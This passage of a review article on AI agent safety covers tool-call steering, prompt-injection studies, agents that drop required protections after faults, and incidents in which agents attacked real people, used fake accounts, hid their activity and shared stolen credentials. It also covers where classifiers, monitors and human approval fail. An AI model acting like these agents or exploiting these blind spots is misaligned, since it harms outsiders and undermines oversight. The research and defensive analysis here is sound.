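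Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested causation more directly, in tasks with no attacker. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a set of requests, only some of which needed a tool. A simple classifier used a model's internal activations, just before it began to reason, to predict whether it would call a tool. Given one run that would end in a tool call and one that would not, the classifier identified which was which more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions matched those of a classifier using activations from the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of runs.

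The researchers then pushed the decision from inside. They took the average activations before runs with a tool call, μ₊, and before runs without one, μ₋, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

At the strongest setting, steering the models changed between 11% and 79% of their decisions when they were reasoning, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering them in an unrelated direction changed none. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) also traced the decision about whether to call a tool to a compact internal direction, and found that tool descriptions and formatting instructions push models towards making a call by default.

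The models often justified the changed decision with made-up reasons. On one benchmark, two model judges agreed on the classification of 58 runs in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 53 of them, the reasoning invented facts, values or user wishes to support the call. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered one set the volume to 100 after reasoning that it should.

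This shows that a model can produce plausible reasons for a decision that came from elsewhere. The reasoning may still have affected the decision, because the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote that reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning on than off, which suggests that the reasoning had some effect.

Jia and colleagues measured how much of the decision remains open after an agent reads an injection. They replayed each AgentDojo run up to that point, then let the agent continue from the same situation four or eight times. If *p*(*s*) is the share of continuations from situation *s* in which the agent follows the injection, and *ȳ* is the overall share, then the part of the outcome already fixed is

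*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)).

*V* is 1 if an agent always complies in half of the situations and never in the other half, because the situation fully determines whether it complies, and 0 if it complies half the time in every situation. For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on, so the situation fixed most of the outcome before the model reasoned but left a substantial part open.

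To see when the agent settled the rest of its decision, the researchers cut its reasoning short at different points and had it continue several times from each cut. In banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what had still been open, and the first 70% settled 62%. Since the situation was the same each time, the text the agent had already written must have affected what it did next.

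An agent's written reasoning can affect its action without revealing why. In one run, a planted instruction asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through, its reasoning had covered last month's bill and an unclear message from the user, but not the password or the planted instruction. The agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations.

### When more reasoning protects

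In the same experiments, turning on reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B across four types of task, and from 94% to 69% for Qwen3-14B in banking. But it raised the rate from 6% to 51% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B in banking, and from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking and workplace messaging. These models are small or older, so the results don't show whether reasoning would raise or lower the rate for a current model.

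Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B most against text that posed as the user, cutting compliance in banking from 60% to 38%. Against an open override, compliance fell only from 36% to 29%, although the agent reasoned for about as long. Jia and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that impersonation gives the agent two apparently legitimate requests to weigh, while an override gives it little to think about.

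Small effects are also easy to misjudge from a single run. In travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points, but 14% of single-run comparisons would have shown an increase.

The content of an agent's reasoning may matter more than its length. In the STAC tests, asking the agent to weigh harms and benefits lost most of its effect after repeated attempts. Repeating the user's request after each tool result did better in the Amazon benchmark, lowering average attack success from 17.0% to 10.4%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, it raised attack success against Qwen3-14B from 81.9% to 83.0%.

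*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that, even without an attacker, a model that thinks for too long starts to assume things about its environment instead of checking them. The researchers therefore prompted agents to gather evidence with their tools. In the refund dispute, an agent would find the authorised total of $899.99 by looking up the order record, not by thinking longer about the buyer's email.

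## Agents that work around a restriction on their own

An agent can break a rule even when no one has misled it. When a service fails or a task is harder than expected, the agent may keep pursuing its goal but ignore the safeguard. ToolPrivBench measured a mild form of this, in which models turned to more powerful tools after temporary errors. In more serious cases in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and at a UK government institute attacked real people and companies that had no part in the tests.

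### How a failed scan becomes an unprotected upload

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studies the "workflow security downgrade", in which an agent carries out a sensitive operation without the protection its original workflow required. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to upload a report to an outside service. The agent is supposed to scan the report for sensitive information and check that it has authorisation before uploading it.

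1. The scanning service returns an error (the failure).
2. The agent looks for another way to finish the upload (replanning).
3. It finds a second upload tool that works without a scan (the alternative tool).
4. The tool sends the unscanned report to the outside service (the unprotected effect).

The user gets the upload they asked for. The agent's context contained no instruction to skip the scan, and a permission check may miss the problem because the company allows the agent to use both upload tools.

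Some workarounds are safe. The agent could have used a different scanner, for example. Similarly, if a backup service fails before the agent edits a file, an ordinary copy protects the original just as well, as long as the agent makes it before editing. If the agent edits first, the same two calls back up the wrong version. Knowing that the agent finished the task and which tools it used is therefore not enough to tell whether the safeguard still worked.

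Ma and colleagues treat the downgrade as an attack. An attacker who can't change the agent's instructions might still use up a quota the agent shares with other software, causing the scanning service to reject requests. But an ordinary outage can produce the same error, so the failure can also happen without an attacker.

### How often agents drop the protection

The researchers built twelve task templates, four each for editing files, uploading files and querying databases, and tested seven models on them in 756 runs. In a third of the runs every service worked. In the rest, the researchers injected faults, either at random or specifically into the service that provided the protection. They judged each run by the files, uploads and queries it produced, not by the agent's account.

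| | No injected faults | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Protection missing for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Protection dropped after a fault | – | 9 runs (3.6%) | 41 runs (16.5%) |

Agents encountered the two kinds of fault at different rates, which explains part of the gap between 9 and 41. Agents still completed the requested task in 39 of these 50 downgraded runs, so a company that measured only task completion would count those 39 as successes.

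In 33.5% of runs, agents worked without the required protection even though nothing had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had no recorded downgrades after a fault, but it had ignored the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Compared with runs without faults, targeted faults raised the share of unprotected runs by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no clear rise for the other four models. Several of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the averages are weak evidence about the best current models.

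A second study of 1,296 runs on four models tested whether clearer information would help, but the wording of the error made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. DeepSeek V4 Pro's downgrades rose from 7 of 36 runs with one fault to 20 of 36 with three. Qwen Plus started at 13 of 36 and did not get worse with more faults.

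In some of these runs the agent could also check a cryptographically signed record of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs the check returned a genuine negative result, and the agent still planned an unprotected operation. The logs from the second study show that every downgrade came in a new response, written after the model received the error, so the agents had not queued the risky call before they learned of the fault.

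### Attaching the requirement to the effect

ARGUS, the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, ties each requirement to an effect instead of a workflow. An upload needs a valid scan, whichever tool performs it. Developers write these requirements, called obligations, into a contract *P* that the agent can't change. Before an action *a* in state *s*, ARGUS finds the obligations that apply, *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*), and works out which are still outstanding:

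*U* = {*o* ∈ *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : the evidence *E* does not validly satisfy *o* in state *s*}.

The action can run only if *U* is empty. When the scan fails, the scanning obligation stays in *U*, but the agent keeps any authorisation it has obtained. The evidence applies only to particular file contents and a particular destination, so an agent that edits the report after scanning must scan it again.

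ARGUS can also try a proposed recovery plan on copies of the files, and it repeats the checks just before each real operation in case something has changed. A scripted test included 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, such as an approval somebody had since revoked. A version that rechecked authorisation rejected all of them, while a version that did not recheck it accepted them all.

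The main evaluation used four models and 864 new runs. All 97 violations occurred in the third of runs that had no enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 scheduled runs with it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a gate should produce this result if every sensitive call passes through it. The amount of work the agents still finished with enforcement is more informative.

With faults injected, GPT-4o mini completed only 25.7% of tasks when ARGUS simply blocked unsafe calls, and 63.6% when ARGUS also explained what was missing and how to supply it. The same guidance raised DeepSeek Flash's completion rate from 77.8% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance. Without enforcement, it completed all 36 of its tasks but kept the protection in only 19, even though it was able to work safely.

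The trial runs on copied files probably contributed little, because ARGUS accepted only 23 recovery plans in the whole experiment. The system also covers only the operations that developers route through it and the obligations they think to write.

### Pressure from a target

An agent can also ignore a rule that makes a target harder to reach, even when every service works. For example, if the marketplace told its support agent to close every case within an hour, the agent could meet the target by issuing refunds without looking up the orders.

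*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios that pressure agents to meet key performance indicators. Four judges assessed 12 frontier models, with an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Safety varied widely between models, and newer generations were not always safer than older ones. Agents could recognise their own behaviour as misaligned when they assessed it afterwards, which suggests that ignorance of the rule was not the main problem.

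*PropensityBench* (2025) gives models dangerous tools and measures whether they would use them, rather than whether they know how. It puts the models under pressure from circumstances that agents commonly face at work. This pressure follows a fixed schedule, whereas an attacker attempting a jailbreak keeps changing the prompt in response to the model's answers. The benchmark's designers think pressure that adapted to the model could expose even more misuse.

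Both benchmarks use invented scenarios, so a sceptic could say that the models were playing along with a story. The incidents of July 2026 happened on the real internet, but that did not settle whether the models involved were doing the same.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* traces the traffic to an agent that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

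The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed the change, and used fake accounts to press one of them to approve it. It also planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times on seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations.

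AISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also gave the agents open internet access, mainly to download tools. The agent therefore did not have to break out of anything to get online. Like the marketplace with its payout tool, AISI had a purpose in mind for the access but had not set a rule that software could enforce.

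AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the challenge look impossible within its intended scope. That would have encouraged the agent to look elsewhere, but it can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

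UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October it had resumed most of its evaluations, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026).

### Replaying the attack with better information

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken them for simulated people, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

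Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because the full record would not fit in the model's context. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its tool calls. Separately, they asked the model directly about the target.

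With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack just as often with the clarifications as without them, and it did so in every run with all 16 in place. The researchers counted a run as continuing if the agent completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

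They then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred one. In practice, a developer would usually put such a rule in the system prompt, which might make it more effective.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

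When Mythos 5 did answer that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that there was no other way in, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was legitimate, and they call this motivated reasoning. It resembles the reasons that models made up for tool calls when researchers steered their activations, although Mythos 5 was not being steered.

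### Are newer models better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and named a legitimate target. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
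|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because of the results in the third column. An agent that holds back because it can't create an email account may go ahead once it is able to create one.

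Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's got worse from one release to the next. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the higher rate for Astra, which AISI tested before the model's public release.

All of these figures are hard to interpret because the models often recognized or suspected that the scenario was artificial. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect the limits of its task. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, so they may have become safer, or they may have become better at noticing when researchers are checking.

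The rates also depend on the scenario. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents from its own cybersecurity tests in July and published an assessment of four of them in September. It built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is a clear improvement but still far above the 1% and 0.3% in AISI's test.

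### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The account in OpenAI's technical report begins two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying and attacked one of the few services it could reach, an internal server that supplied software packages. The attack failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server.

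Four days later, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to post notes, because they used a shared credential that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. By 26 May, agents had used information from the message board to get onto the internet through a flaw in the server.

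OpenAI had chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

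On 8 July, a day after the repairs, agents running an unreleased research model found a new way to leave messages, by writing them into folder names. OpenAI notes that it had trained this model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. The model may have learned in training that such workarounds succeed, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Agents also found a previously unknown flaw in the package server and used it to reach the internet.

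The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test, including solutions. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted the credentials on the message board for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production machines, read internal credentials and download four private code repositories. The research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

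Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted anomaly detection first detected the attack. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

Fortune (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass ExploitGym and may not have regarded this as cheating. OpenAI likewise calls the intrusion a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. Nearly all of the steps make sense mainly as ways to get a file, a credential or an answer.

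### Four explanations

Over-eager task completion describes all the cases in this section better than it explains them. Ma and colleagues' agents finished the upload, Mythos 5 was trying to solve its challenge, and the OpenAI agents were trying to do better on a test. But Opus 5.5 had the same task as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations and did not attack anyone, so a difficult goal alone does not make an agent ignore its limits.

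Some agents misread what they have permission to do. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed in September, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with the same name and attacked that instead. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An agent that has made an honest mistake should respond this way. Mythos 5 did not respond this way to AISI's clarifications, and neither did the agents that received signed confirmation that a protection was missing.

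Mythos 5 often stated that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic initially took such statements at face value. In July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think that the real internet was part of the exercise, but by September it had changed its view. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while claiming that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same tool results without the task history, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not.

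So the model's stated belief seems to have depended partly on what it needed to be true. The belief still had some effect on its actions, since Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replays once the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased Anthropic model also stopped an attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, although it carried on in most replays of the same run. AISI's replays also have a weakness here, because they were simulations and a model that detected this would have been right to discount some of the clarifications.

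The most worrying explanation is that the agents had goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of this in its four incidents, where the models did not pursue anything beyond the assigned exercise, work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. In other cases, agents did hide their actions and cooperate, but in service of the assigned task. Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity in the AISI incident and left messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These cases show that agents can go wrong in ways other than persisting at a task, but they are not evidence that Mythos 5 had a hidden goal.

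The evidence best fits the explanation that the agents gave too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the people in the way, and that their reasoning was biased in the same direction. This is still a form of misalignment, as both AISI and Anthropic say, but neither has established its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. Adding more exercises aimed at alignment reduced the biased reasoning.

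Each explanation suggests a different remedy for those deploying agents. A clearer statement of scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. Removing impossible tasks would have taken away the obstacle that set off OpenAI's agents in May. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even with an explicit prohibition in its notes, so an agent like that needs a limit it cannot reason its way around, such as a network with no connection to the maintainer.

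## What filters, model judges and human approval fail to see

Most guardrails rely on a model or a person to read something and decide whether it is acceptable, unlike a missing network connection, which stops an agent whatever it concludes. The reviewer can decide wrongly because of poor reasoning or because the material they read leaves out the fact that matters.

| Guardrail | What it covers | What it decides | What it can miss |
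|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Everything in the model's context | Whether the model proposes the call | Facts from outside, such as who owns an order |
| Input filter | Text on its way to the model | Whether the text looks like an attack | A false statement that resembles ordinary data |
| Output filter | Text the model produces, often only the final answer | Whether the text may go further | Calls the agent made before answering |
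| Model judge | The proposed call and some of its context | Whether the call may run | Limits that nobody stated |
| Reasoning monitor | The agent's written reasoning | Whether the reasoning shows bad intent | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Human approval | The request on the screen | Whether the call may run | Effects the request doesn't list |

Making these guardrails stricter limits what an agent can do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. At the strictest setting, an agent reads no outside data, so outsiders can't plant instructions in that data. But a marketplace's support agent has to read strangers' emails. Its guardrails must separate good emails from bad ones, and stricter settings usually block more of both.

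### Refusal training and filters

With refusal training, the agent itself decides whether to refuse, and it can use its whole context, which is more than the other guardrails see. That context includes any hostile text, so an attack that misleads the agent can also disable the guardrail. Even without an attack, training can't supply missing facts about the case.

Claude Code's input filter scans the results of tool calls, such as files and web pages. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, then passes it on. If the filter is wrong, a warning does less damage than deletion, but the agent still has to decide whether to trust the content. Amazon's refund tests showed that filters are also weaker against planted falsehoods than against planted commands.

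A filter can look stronger in published tests than it is if the attacks were not designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

An output filter that reads only the final answer can't stop calls the agent made before answering. In the *Silent Egress* tests, the agent sent the secret out in a network request before it gave its answer.

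The agent's answer may also be a poor guide to what it did. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an evaluator that decides whether an agent has reached the user's goal. The evaluator runs no commands and reads no files, so it relies on the conversation. It can assess a goal such as passing a named set of tests, because the results appear there, but an agent can pass the check for "finish the project" by saying it has finished. This evaluator decides when work stops, not whether an action is safe, but a safety check limited to the same information would have the same weakness.

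### Claude Code's auto mode

A model judge can assess each call before it runs. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes. In 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software makes most of these decisions.

Auto mode lets read-only tools run without a check. It also permits edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other calls, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them.

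The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a bad call. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If a hostile file leads an agent to send secrets to an outside address, the classifier can block the call without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send them. But without tool results, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

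Delegation creates a similar problem, because a check inside a subagent would treat the main agent's instructions as the user's request. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the user's actual request is still available, and again when the subagent returns its results.

The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything that check flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

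| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more missed actions in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

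Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this and other changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The tests used synthetic attacks, so these figures can't be compared with the 17%.

### When nobody stated the limit

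The classifier did much worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks that left the target or the risk unclear. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions it did assess, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

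*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It reports a later test, on the same tasks, of the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and were not significantly more likely to block those actions than authorised ones.

But for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only that user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Even with a record of who owned every file, a checker could therefore fail to flag the deletion of other people's files.

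The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, and a stricter setting alone would not have reduced both. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These agents had apparently been guessing what the user meant, whereas Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit prohibition. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than the instructions most users would write.

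Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with a stronger checker. In Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

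The checkers also need information about what a call affects. When the scope was stated in a common test procedure, models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without earlier tool results and 4% with them. A cancellation command may contain only a number, and the job owner's name may appear only in an earlier lookup. Anthropic's decision to remove tool results therefore has a drawback, although including them would expose the classifier to planted text. Yang and colleagues didn't test attacks on the checkers, so their results don't show which choice is safer overall.

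A checker may rate an action as poorly authorised and still approve it. When the scope was stated, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and allowed 16 of them. Its reasons for 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

### One verdict or five answers

A judge's verdict may also depend on how its designers frame the question. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, tested a system that splits the decision into parts. For each proposed call, a language model answers five questions:

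- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or expose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments in the call?

Each question has a fixed set of answers. Ordinary code then applies a list of rules to the answers given and blocks any combination that no rule covers. Suppose Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a planted note in the transaction history contains an instruction to pay Eve instead. The payment tool serves Alice's goal, but her request doesn't justify sending the money to Eve, so a rule blocks the call.

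To measure the effect of this structure, the researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system. They gave the same model the same information but asked it only to allow or deny the call. They tested both versions on samples of prompt injection attacks from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success, direct verdict → structured | Tasks completed, direct verdict → structured |
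|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61% → 0.20% | 41.96% → 45.66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.25% → 0.00% | 12.75% → 29.25% |

Attacks rarely succeeded against either version, so the clearer benefit is that the agent completed more tasks, especially with Qwen3-235B. A direct judge can keep the attack success rate low by blocking so much that the agent can't finish its work.

The structure also made decisions somewhat more consistent. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each on MiniMax-M2.7. The direct verdict stayed the same in all 20 runs for 16 queries, and the structured verdict did so for 21. They describe this as 31% more consistent, but the difference is only five queries, and the structured verdict still changed at least once for the other 29. The model gave the same five answers in every run for only three queries. The rules hid some of this variation because different sets of answers can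 lead to the same verdict.

Fixed rules can't correct a wrong answer from the model. In another test, the researchers gave the model 95 malicious calls along with text stating which answers would get each call approved. The model then underrated the risk of 16.8% of the calls, but its answers about the tool and the arguments still led the rules to block all 95. The result supports splitting up the decision, although the test covered only one model and one form of attack.

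### Written reasoning

A reasoning monitor checks the model's reasoning, which Anthropic designed its classifier to ignore. Anthropic considers the two complementary. The monitor can flag a harmful plan behind a harmless-looking call, and the classifier can flag a call that breaks a rule even when the model keeps its plan out of its reasoning.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss misuse when the reasoning gives little warning, as in Jia and colleagues' password case, or when it is false, as when Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

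The problem may be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what they reveal. It adds that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning.

### Approval by a person

A person can know things that aren't available to any model in the system, such as which files a colleague still needs. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and it put the figure at 97% in August. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them.

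Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to permission requests in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

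This comparison probably favours the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a developer managing a live database might read more carefully. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas auto mode performs much worse when the danger depends on an unstated limit. Still, the decline over a session is strong evidence that frequent requests wear people down.

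Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users who choose auto mode may do different work, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

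In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Approvals that omit the effects

Even an attentive person can approve an action they would have refused if they had known its effects. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, study approval records that name a command correctly but omit some of its effects. For example, a person may approve the installation of a software package without being shown that the package may then run a script of its own.

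The researchers sort effects into six classes, including starting a process, changing a file and using the network. If *R* is the set of effects in the approval record and *E* is the set of effects that occur, the record has a gap whenever

*E* ⊄ *R*.

In one installation of Vite, a popular web development tool, *R* contained only "process", while *E* contained "process" and "file".

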